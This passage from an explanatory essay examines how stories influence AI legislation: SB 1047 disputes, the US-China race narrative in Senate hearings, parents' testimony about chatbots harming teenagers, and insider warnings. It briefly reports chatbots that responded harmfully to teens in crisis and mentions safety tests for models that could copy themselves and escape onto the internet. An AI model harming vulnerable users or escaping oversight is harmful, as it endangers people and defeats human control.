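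The bill's cost threshold matters most for judging this story. The July version, quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The investor who backed Apple in 1976 put in $92,000 and secured a $250,000 credit line, according to Audia and Rider. The funding that got Apple out of its garage totaled a little under $2 million in 2024 prices, about one-fiftieth of the threshold.

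Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares several of the opponents' claims with the bill's text. The table shows how lawmakers then changed the bill.

| Opponents' claim | Bill before the final amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Developers certified their safety work under penalty of perjury, a crime that requires a knowingly false statement | Civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the state |
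| Developers must guarantee that a model is safe | "Reasonable assurance", which the bill said did not mean certainty | "Reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law |
| Developers must be able to shut down open models that other people have downloaded | Copies the developer controlled, though one clause lacked this limit | Only models the developer controls |
| The bill covers start-ups | Models costing over $100 million to train, and versions altered with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, but only if the alteration cost over $10 million |

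Y Combinator's letter falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Failing to anticipate something is not a lie. In the Politico newsletter *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), Wiener called the claim "completely and utterly untrue", but by then people had repeated it across the internet. The image of a founder in a cell is easier to remember than a correction that depends on the legal meaning of "willfully".

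Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful version of the argument in an August letter to Wiener. The firm accepted that perjury requires more than a mistake, but said executives would have to swear to uncertain judgements about which disasters their models might cause. For fear of leaving something out, their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the lists useless. Large companies could absorb the legal bills more easily than start-ups. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Chris Lengerich, a start-up founder, raised a related objection to a version of the bill that required developers to say whether a model might have hazardous capabilities before they had trained it. He thought this was impossible.

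The firm also argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups for long, because some already raised more than that to train models. A few have, but a company that spends $100 million on one model can afford a safety plan. The firm forecast that the law would soon cover many more models because computing power was growing. But under the July definition, a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million. If computing became ten times cheaper, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $10 million, and the law would not cover it.

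The letter's point about altered models was stronger, since the July version of the bill set no minimum cost for them. At the price implied by the bill's threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, so few small firms would have reached that level, but prices would fall. The final version set a minimum cost. The letter also objected that a new state agency could change the thresholds from 2027 with few limits.

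Opponents of SB 1047 also warned that start-ups would flee California. The Nation (2024) considered an exodus unlikely because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so a company would have to give up the California market to escape it. Andreessen Horowitz disputed that reading. It named companies, such as Tesla, that had moved their headquarters or built large sites elsewhere, but they made those decisions years before SB 1047. Its better evidence was that Apple and Meta had recently said they would withhold some AI products from the European Union. This shows that large companies sometimes keep a product out of a market with strict rules, but not that founders move away.

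### Who the stories persuaded

The opponents of SB 1047 did not win over the legislature. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024), and the legislature approved the final version in August. The opponents' stories may still have changed the bill's contents. According to Brookings, misrepresentations probably helped to remove the "reasonable assurance" standard. But Anthropic, a large AI company that explained what it wanted changed, requested the amendment that weakened the bill most, which stopped the state from suing over careless safety practices before harm was imminent.

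Some members of Congress also opposed the bill. *Lies and deception*, by the newsletter writer Lovely, who supported the bill, traces how claims passed from one opponent to another. Nancy Pelosi cited the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and other House members in her statement against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same members. This sequence doesn't show that any of them changed their minds, but it does show how a claim can gain authority without anyone checking it against the bill's text.

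Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month, he had said the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to CBS News, which echoes the founders' story. But his main objections in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) were that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used a model for risky purposes. Someone mainly worried about start-ups would be unlikely to object that the bill left out small models. He may have had both concerns, or he may have wanted a reason that sounded tougher on the industry.

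After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and other researchers to help design new rules. Li's start-up had raised $230 million, and she had argued in Fortune that the bill would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). The founders' side therefore gained a say in the new rules, although Li was also one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53 to replace SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. To avoid overburdening small start-ups, the committee limited the main duties to companies with annual revenue above $100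 million. The threshold in the final law is $500 million.

A story about vulnerable founders supports that exemption, but it does not justify also giving Google, Meta and OpenAI a much lighter law than the one they had opposed. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 puts into law what major companies already claimed to be doing.

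## Does the story of a race against China change policy?

Opponents of SB 1047 described start-up founders as victims of an overreaching state. In Washington, the potential victim is more often the whole country. If Congress slows American companies down, the argument goes, China will overtake them and set the rules for everyone else. Members of both parties and technology executives now tell each other this story. It is hard to show that the story has changed a law, partly because people use it to argue for opposite policies.

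### The nation as hero

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an unusually complete version of the story to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). He left his script to describe growing up in St. Louis during the internet boom, when he lived in an attic and stayed up all night learning to program. He said he could "draw a straight line" from there to founding OpenAI. He said all the internet companies were American, and he thought it "no accident" that the AI revolution was happening in America too. He had recently driven past the old house at night and seen a light in the top window. He hoped a child was up there with ChatGPT, planning the next company, and said this was, to him, "the magic of this country."

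This founder story gives the country a share of the credit, and it also explains how national exceptionalism fits with the race story. If America is special, its defeat in AI would be a loss for the world, whereas if rich countries were much alike, the winner would matter mainly to shareholders. In his written *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said that an American-led AI built on democratic values must prevail over "an authoritarian one". He did not name China, but the hearing's title was "Winning the AI Race". The four chief executives at the 2020 antitrust hearing had also described foreign competition as a contest between ideologies.

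Altman's story leaves out the Cold War research money that helped build Silicon Valley. It did get the senators' attention. Eric Schmitt, a Republican who also comes from St. Louis, said it had inspired him and asked OpenAI to invest in the city. When Altman agreed with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk, she asked whether he had figured that out in his attic. Neither exchange suggests that the story changed a senator's position.

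The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, had already added to the national story by arguing that light rules would win the AI race. He said that Washington chose light rules for the internet in the 1990s while Europe chose heavy ones, and that the American economy, about the same size as Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50 per cent larger. Charles and Kendall's experiments showed that people readily accept a causal story built around accurate figures. Cruz himself attributed the gap to both technology and the shale energy boom, and the shale boom had nothing to do with internet rules.

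Many Americans want the United States to lead in AI but do not believe that it does. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of adults surveyed in June 2026 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Three times as many people said China was the more advanced country as said the United States was, though many were unsure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes an earlier survey in which people more familiar with AI tools cared more about American leadership.

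The impression that China is ahead in AI predates ChatGPT. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, describes a survey that asked some Americans to rate their own country's AI research and others to rate China's. About 46 per cent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52 per cent said the same of China's. A witness who tells legislators that the American lead is narrow may therefore be more optimistic about the country's position than much of the public.

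### Three ideas in six hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how ideas like these came up in six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then looked for recurring themes in passages of one to six lines, writing memos as she read on the beliefs about AI that speakers shared.

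She identifies three such beliefs. The first is that AI will bring vast benefits. The second is that its development is inevitable, as when William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". The third, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building AI. Rijul Gupta, the head of Deep Media, contrasted China's state-driven regulation with Europe's focus on rights and America's reliance on markets, and warned the senators not to copy China.

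Leach argues that these beliefs discourage regulation because present harms seem small beside vast future benefits, and limits seem pointless if nobody can stop the technology. She also finds a contradiction: witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The race story could resolve this contradiction, since AI could be unstoppable worldwide while America's share of it remained easy to lose.

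Her most useful observation is that senators dropped the industry's caveats. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", alongside screening X-rays, which AI could already do. Graeber and colleagues' work on memory suggests one reason, which is that a qualification is easier to forget than something as vivid as a cancer cure. But the industry did not always include caveats. Dally said without qualification that AI "will revolutionize" health care, education and other fields.

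The evidence that industry dominated the hearings is less clear than Leach suggests. She writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but her own appendix lists 21 witnesses, with eight labelled as technology industry alone. Another five have a mixed label or used to work in the industry, and some of them came to criticise it, such as William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing for insiders. The eight are 38 per cent of the witnesses, which is not an overwhelming share but is about four times the share of corporate witnesses that Ban and colleagues found across all congressional hearings.

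The order of events also weakens her account. She writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry representatives had laid it out, and cites Senator Chris Coons's worry about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party. But Coons said this at the first hearing, and her industry examples about foreign rivals come from Dally at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Senator Cory Booker likewise used the genie metaphor two hearings before Dally did.

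She also reads Altman's remark that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies as a case for "unfettered" AI development. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman made the remark while explaining which systems should need a licence, and went on to suggest drawing a line at those "that need to be licensed in a very intense way".

Leach writes as an opponent of the industry. She believes AI models copy their training material without learning and will never live up to their promoters' claims. AI's progress has made that judgement hard to defend, but readers can reject it and still accept that senators repeated promises without the qualifications. Her method can't show that testimony influenced anyone. She gives examples of each idea without counting how often it appeared, and she didn't measure what senators believed before they heard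 the witnesses.

### Altman in 2023 and 2025

At the first of those hearings, on 16 May 2023, Altman asked for regulation. The Republican Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a federal licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Later, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would impose. Altman proposed:

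1. an agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away
2. safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, for instance to see whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet
3. audits by independent experts

He told another senator that the licence was meant for much more powerful future systems, not for existing models. He suggested basing the threshold on either the amount of computing used to train a model or what the model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency, so the industry was not united.

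Two years later, Cruz asked the witnesses how much following Europe and creating "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would harm America's chances in the race. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the hearing | A Judiciary subcommittee with a Democratic chair | The Commerce Committee with a Republican chair |
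| Government approval before release | A licence and required tests for the most powerful models | "Disastrous", if heavy-handed |
| Who should set standards | A new agency, with outside auditors | The industry, with government possibly adopting the result |
| Main worry about regulation | Burdening small companies and researchers | Slowing America down |

The two answers are not strictly contradictory, because Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general, whereas Altman's 2023 proposal applied only above a threshold. But Altman did not draw that distinction in 2025 or mention that he had once asked for a licence. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said no, "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He also agreed with Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. He appears to have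 moved from proposing a specific regulator to accepting regulation in principle while opposing the main form it might take.

### Who followed whom?

The story of a race against China may have persuaded Congress to want less regulation. Or Congress may have changed its view for other reasons, and the companies adapted their testimony to suit it.

Companies and their allies promoted the story early. In *US-China AI Race* (2023), published a month before Altman's first hearing, the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, argued that industry and national security figures were using the race to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to seek state support for AI. Three years earlier, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had recommended public funding for AI research infrastructure.

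An industry idea has also become part of official thinking before. Leach cites Waldman (2021), who studied more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. At every one, technology executives described privacy as users controlling their own data. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance often deferred to the industry's practices. This still doesn't prove that the industry persuaded regulators, since they may have liked the idea independently.

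The timing in 2025 better fits the idea that companies adapt their stories to legislators' views. By then, Republicans had won the Senate and the White House, and President Donald Trump had made removing obstacles to AI a priority. The Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that it would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could secure American dominance. At the hearing, Cruz described the race, cast Europe as the villain and asked the question about harm, and Altman said Cruz's opening statement had inspired his attic story. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the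 vibes".

Legislators had also worried about China without prompting from AI companies. Liu and Li (2026), in *When Science Communication Meets Politics*, used software to sort the questions that House members asked TikTok's chief executive in March 2023 into topics. Topics tied to the Chinese Communist Party made up 26.75 per cent of the questioning, and topics about ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, 19.92 per cent. TikTok was an obvious target for such questions, but the hearing took place two months before Altman's first appearance.

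At that appearance, senators used China as a reason to regulate. Graham told Altman that no system of rules would work without doing "something about the China part of it". In one set of questions, Coons raised China, warned against regulating AI as late as Congress had regulated social media, and asked whether Europe's approach was the right one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties supported the idea of a federal AI agency. The fear of China therefore came before most of the resistance to regulation and can't by itself explain it.

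Different committees with different chairs held the two hearings, so comparing them can't show that any senator changed her mind. Klobuchar questioned witnesses at both, and in 2025 she was still promoting a bill to set guardrails for the riskiest uses of AI. To test whether the story persuades senators, researchers would have to follow the same members over time.

The May hearing fits a more modest account, in which legislators use companies' stories to argue for what they already want. Afterwards, Cruz said that all four witnesses had agreed that heavy regulation would be "disastrous", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Only Altman had used the word. Lisa Su of the chip company AMD said she agreed with him, Brad Smith of Microsoft objected specifically to pre-approval, and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave said only that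 a patchwork of rules would cause friction. Cruz overstated their agreement in support of a position he already held. Liu and Li cite similar behaviour at hearings on higher education, where legislators played up or played down academics' testimony to suit their goals.

Legislators who agreed about the race still disagreed about policy. The same month, a House committee put a clause in its budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Senators had many reasons to reject the clause, including states' rights, but the vote shows that a popular story about China was not enough to pass a sweeping ban on state regulation.

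The executive branch has not acted as if it were in an all-out race either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the government has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not appeared. Such sales may make commercial sense, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing matters more than winning.

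### What surveys can measure

Researchers could test the story's effect by asking randomly chosen people about an AI safety rule, with and without a warning about China. No such experiment has turned up, among legislators or the public, so there is no estimate of how much the warning lowers support for AI safety rules.

The closest test concerns military spending. In the survey experiment that GovAI reports, everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles:

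- a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity

Participants then said whether they agreed with investing more in military AI, and with cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The official's article made little difference to either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent.

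The experiment can't show how the race story affects someone who has not heard it, because even the comparison group read about an arms race. The call to stay ahead may have added little to what people had just read. The result for Musk's warning is also less certain than it seems, because Hawking's article contained much the same warning and had little effect. The difference may lie in the messenger, the wording or chance. With six comparisons (three articles and two questions), a chance finding is more likely than with one, as in the childcare experiment.

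Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (a correlation of −0.05). Mentioning China did not have an especially strong effect in this study or in Schiff and Schiff's e-mail experiment, but both took place before ChatGPT's release.

More recent polls have asked voters to choose between AI safety and a lead over China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In an earlier survey by the same firm, Change Research, most voters also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating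 China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) describes a similar result, but the poll was sponsored by a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for limits on AI.

These polls show that a majority of voters put rules first when they have to choose. The polls don't measure how many people the China argument wins over. Suppose that 70 per cent of voters support a safety rule when nobody mentions China and 55 per cent support it when a pollster does. The argument would have won over 15 per cent of voters. But a poll that asked only the second question would still find majority support for the rule, so the argument would seem to have failed. Legislators may also respond differently from voters, since they hear from companies and defence officials far more often.

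### Senators turn the story on Nvidia

At the May 2025 hearing, the race against China was mostly an argument for giving companies more freedom, but a year later senators were using it to argue for restraining them.

On 11 June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, said that the country "cannot afford" to let China gain a technological edge (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Another Republican, Jim Banks, said that no contest mattered more for America's future.

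IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports that David Feith, a former National Security Council official, testified that policymakers should be "very worried" about advanced chips reaching China, because they could strengthen its military and help its companies compete. He endorsed three bipartisan bills to tighten export controls, which chip companies would not welcome. The Democrat Elizabeth Warren also complained about the millions of American chips going to China. Several Republicans replied that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors. Both sides wanted to beat China, so appealing to the race could not settle whether to sell it chips.

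The committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on 3 December. In his opening statement, Scott said that "losing this race is not an option", and neither was "playing fast and loose with national security" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He cited reports that smugglers and intermediaries were moving advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, and that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

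Scott still told a story of American exceptionalism, praising risk-takers who bring the American dream to more places and give the nation its strength. But his heroes were the country and its law-abiding innovators, and he warned that "profit will never come before patriotism". Warren went further and accused Huang of boosting profits for years by endangering national security. She also blamed the Trump administration for letting him, so she used the race story against the president as well.

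Huang answered with evidence about the company's conduct and an apology of sorts. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes his opening statement, in which he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or was going to. The company had developed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips, and had created new posts to oversee compliance. Under questioning, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Singapore-based Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes.

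Warren accused Huang of having lied when he said Nvidia had no evidence of chips being diverted. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting them. Statements about what a company believed are hard to disprove and don't establish where the chips went. Huang also said that after more than 30 years of building the business, he "did not see clearly enough until recently Nvidia's place in geopolitics".

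That admission is striking because Nvidia had been discussing geopolitics with senators for years. In 2023, Dally asked them to balance national security against "preserving the U.S. lead" in AI. He used the lead to argue for caution about controls, but by December 2026 senators of both parties were citing it as a reason to tighten them. An executive who persuades legislators that the nation's fate depends on a technology also gives them a reason to supervise the company that makes it.

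The December hearing suggests that companies can't control the policy conclusions that legislators draw from the race story. It doesn't prove that the story caused the pressure, because reports of smuggling would have alarmed Congress anyway and Warren had criticised the chip trade before. The hearing had also produced demands for documents, not a new law.

### The rivalry and the rhetoric

The rivalry is real. Chinese companies are competing for customers, and some buyers want American chips badly enough to smuggle them. Altman told Cruz in 2025 that American models were the best in the world but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time", though the gap is hard to measure. Smith gave a commercial reason to hurry. Only 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States and 18 per cent in China, so the market elsewhere is larger than both. Customers who build on one country's technology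 are hard to win back, as the Chinese company Huawei showed with 5G mobile networks. Feith's military argument does not depend on market share, since an army could use advanced chips even if no foreign customer bought Chinese AI.

Critics object mainly to the rivalry's influence on American politics. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an "open secret" in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. The article argues that the story misrepresents China's actual priorities in AI and undermines cooperation between the two countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race leads politicians to sacrifice domestic rules, and finds such talk in both parties. President Joe Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world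 in AI.

The people who tell the story disagree about what winning means. Senator Andy Kim asked the witnesses in 2025 what the race was. Smith had defined winning as getting the rest of the world to adopt American technology, which Microsoft sells. Altman wanted the whole world to use American technology "from the chips at the bottom to the applications on the top", and admitted in a later answer that he was "talking my book a little bit", meaning promoting his own interests. Schatz said the aim was for American values to prevail. Scott, in December 2026, spoke of a race to "control machine intelligence".

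These definitions lead to different policies, as the table shows.

| Speaker | What could cost America the race | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz, senator | Rules like Europe's | Light federal regulation and fewer state rules |
| Ted Budd, senator | Slow permits for power plants | Faster approval |
| Maria Cantwell, senator | Weak research and a lack of common standards | Public science funding and federal standards |
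| Lisa Su, AMD | Too few engineers | More skilled immigration |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | Limits on the number of chips that many countries can buy | Remove the limits but stop diversion to China |
| David Feith, former security official | American chips in Chinese hands | Tighter export controls |
| Tim Scott, senator | Companies that put profit before security | Investigation and continued oversight |

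Some of these remedies are compatible, and each speaker may be right about a particular obstacle. But accepting that America must stay ahead does almost nothing to help a legislator judge which remedy would keep it ahead. That depends on technical evidence, such as how many months an approval process would take or how many chips reach China through other countries.

The fictional executive with the eye program has the same gap in her argument. She told the senators that a federal licence would give China the lead. But the licence would apply to any program that American clinics use, including a Chinese one, so it would not favour her rival at home. Her warning holds only if the cost of getting the licence would weaken her company abroad, where the Chinese firm could sell without one. She could support that with figures on costs, delays and foreign sales. But foreign buyers might prefer a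 program that had passed an American safety review, in which case the licence would help her company compete.

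## How do people who warn about AI use stories?

People who warn about AI want legislators to fear what chatbots are doing now or what later systems might do, whereas executives who tell the race story want them to fear losing to China. Parents have told lawmakers that a chatbot harmed their child, former employees have described what they saw inside their companies, and campaigners have described a catastrophe that has not happened. Stories in favour of regulation can mislead legislators as easily as stories against it.

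### Parents before a Senate subcommittee

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI chatbots had harmed their teenage sons, two of whom had died. The official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), shows that they testified under oath alongside Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. No company sent a witness, although the Republican chair, Josh Hawley, said he had invited them. Before anyone testified, Hawley cast the companies as villains by saying that their only motive was profit.

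The parents had watched their sons change and had read saved conversations, so they knew some things better than any expert could. They knew much less about how common such harm was.

| Claim | Basis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harmed this boy | A parent's observations and the conversations | Whether he would have come to harm without it |
| Parental controls did not protect him | His mother had set controls and screen-time limits | How often such controls fail |
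| This is "not a rare or isolated case" | Megan Garcia's talks with other parents | How many families it has happened to |
| The crisis affects millions of teenagers | Torney's poll, in which three in four teenagers used AI companions | How many users come to harm |
| Meta's chatbot responds badly to a teenager in crisis | Torney's test accounts, which got suitable help in about one conversation in five | Whether real conversations go the same way |

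If a company tells senators that careful parents can always keep their children safe, one careful family whose child was harmed is enough to disprove the claim. But a few such cases are weak evidence of how common serious harm is. If 15 million teenagers used chatbots (an invented figure), three families could come forward whether serious harm happened to 150 of those teenagers (one in 100,000) or 15,000 (one in 1,000).

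All three parents had also sued the companies, which gives them a financial interest and the companies a reason to dispute their accounts. Senators who discount an executive's story for self-interest should do the same with the parents' stories, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the witness. The conversations provide some, but Garcia said that the company behind Character.AI had withheld some of her son's messages as trade secrets.

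### What followed, and what the testimony caused

The senior Democrat, Dick Durbin, said the full committee had once voted unanimously on online threats to children because families had told its members "real life stories". But Prinstein, who had warned the same committee about social media in 2023, testified that he had seen "little Federal action" since. Stories may have helped bills through a committee without getting them through Congress.

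Before any parent had spoken, Durbin also described his planned AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue AI companies. The day's testimony therefore cannot have given him the idea, though the parents' earlier lawsuits might have. In October, Hawley and other senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Torney had asked for limits of this kind at the hearing, so this bill is more closely linked to the testimony, but others had proposed such limits too.

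California's legislature passed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, shortly before the hearing in Washington, so the testimony there can't explain the vote. The governor signed the bill in October.

The clearest effect was on Hawley's own investigation, which he had already begun. Two days after the hearing, he demanded documents from five companies and cited the parents' testimony, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer told NPR (2025) that they were redesigning their chatbots to be safer, but they were also under pressure from lawsuits. IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reports that several families had sued, and that another sued on the day of the hearing.

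### Laws that carry a victim's story

Legislators often name a bill after a victim, so that one family's story stays attached to it until the vote. In Roll Call's *Putting a face on a bill* (2011), Senator Tom Harkin said that Ryan White's story had been critical to an AIDS law, because moving personal accounts are "what sticks with you". The civil liberties lawyer Harvey Silverglate objected that the practice favours laws that nobody has thought through.

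*The power of victim narrative* (Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on how victims' stories affect support for bills. The figures here come from *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* (Petrova, 2026). In the first experiment, 112 students read a real bill to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention. All those who also read about Rosemary, a teenager who had spent six weeks in solitary confinement, supported the bill, compared with about three-quarters of those who read only the legal text. In the second, 194 adults read a bill to monitor parolees for drugs and alcohol, and a victim's story raised support from about 60 to nearly 80 per cent.

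The third experiment, with 365 students, tested the victim's name and the story separately. The story raised support, while the name alone made no significant difference. Sympathy seemed to explain the effect in the second experiment but not in the third, so the researchers can't yet say why stories work here. One legitimate reason may be that the story helped students understand the bill. Some students who read only the legal text opposed the first bill because they thought it promoted solitary confinement, but nobody who read about Rosemary made that mistake.

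These participants were voters who faced no costs, and most already liked the bills. Legislators may react differently, as they did to the childcare story. A victim's story could still influence a legislator who expects voters to react as Reed's participants did.

### Insiders who give something up

Parents can describe what a product did but rarely what happened inside the company. One father alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week to beat its competitors. An employee who worked on those tests could confirm or deny it.

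Congress has looked for such witnesses, including William Saunders, who testified at the 2024 hearing for insiders. According to Hawley, a week before the parents spoke, two Meta whistleblowers told senators that the company knew its platforms harmed children.

Jacob Coxon, the best-known insider of 2026, first made his case online. On 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He complained that the two companies were not developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026). Within two days the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have become his, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" its valuation.

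That detail matters because people who would lose money by giving a warning have less reason to give a false one. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory is cutting corners on safety. The table uses invented figures to show how much a warning should change her estimate.

| | Researcher who gives up shares | Executive at a rival company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the laboratory is cutting corners | 30% | 60% |
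| Chance of a warning if it is not | 3% | 40% |
| Senator's estimate after the warning | 71% | 27% |

The rival would often complain either way, so she learns little from the complaint. Coxon's sacrifice also counters the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise how powerful their products are.

The calculation assumes that the senator picked one researcher and asked, but worried researchers come forward and the rest stay silent. If a perfectly careful laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and 3 per cent of them would give a false warning, she should expect 30 warnings. One resignation is therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests, and she needs to know how many colleagues with the same information agree.

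At least one senior colleague agreed with Coxon about the danger, though not about the company's conduct. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, wrote that Coxon was "correct". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and admitting that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

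Giving something up to issue a warning is also better evidence that the speaker is sincere than that the speaker is right. Coxon saw how two companies work and what his colleagues believe. He has not seen AI escape human control, so his warning about that is an informed forecast. A person may also have motives other than money, such as wanting influence or vindication.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Jacob Coxon's post with bringing three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate together on one bill. The article also says the post reignited a bipartisan push, which suggests the effort had begun earlier. The post gave Coxon access to legislators without lobbyists or donations. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the city council's speaker, Julie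 Menin, asked him to testify on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI bills.

Forlini argues that Coxon alarmed people without telling them what to do. In the terms of the Narrative Policy Framework, Coxon's story had a setting, villains and potential victims, but no moral that a legislator could write into a bill.

### A disaster with no past cases

Coxon was warning about something that has never happened. The executive with the eye program can cite Rosa or a trial at 40 clinics, but nobody can cite an example or a statistic for human extinction. The remaining type of evidence that Hoeken compared is a causal argument, which here would explain how the disaster might happen. A scenario turns that argument into a story by adding dates, characters and decisions.

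The best-known of these stories is *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary AI company month by month as its systems speed up their own development, and one of its two endings is fatal for humanity. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read it. Asked about a pause in AI development, he answered with the story about losing a race, worrying that China might not pause too.

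Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a plot has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a 33 per cent chance. A sixth such step lowers that to 26 per cent, even if it makes the plot feel more complete. The general warning can be more likely than any single plot because there may be many routes to a disaster. A critic who shows that one step in *AI 2027* is implausible therefore weakens that plot, but not every other route.

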